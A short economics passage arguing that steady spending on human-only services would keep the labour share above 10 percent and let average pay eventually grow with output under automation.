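Even limited demand for human service could keep average pay growing in the long run. Suppose people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only humans could supply, and all of that money went to the workers. The labour share could then not fall below 10 percent. If it fell to that level from 60 percent today, average pay would pass its present level once output per worker had risen sixfold, and would grow with output from then on. Many accountants and programmers would have to become carers, teachers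 or performers, and customers would have to keep paying for human service even after trying a machine.
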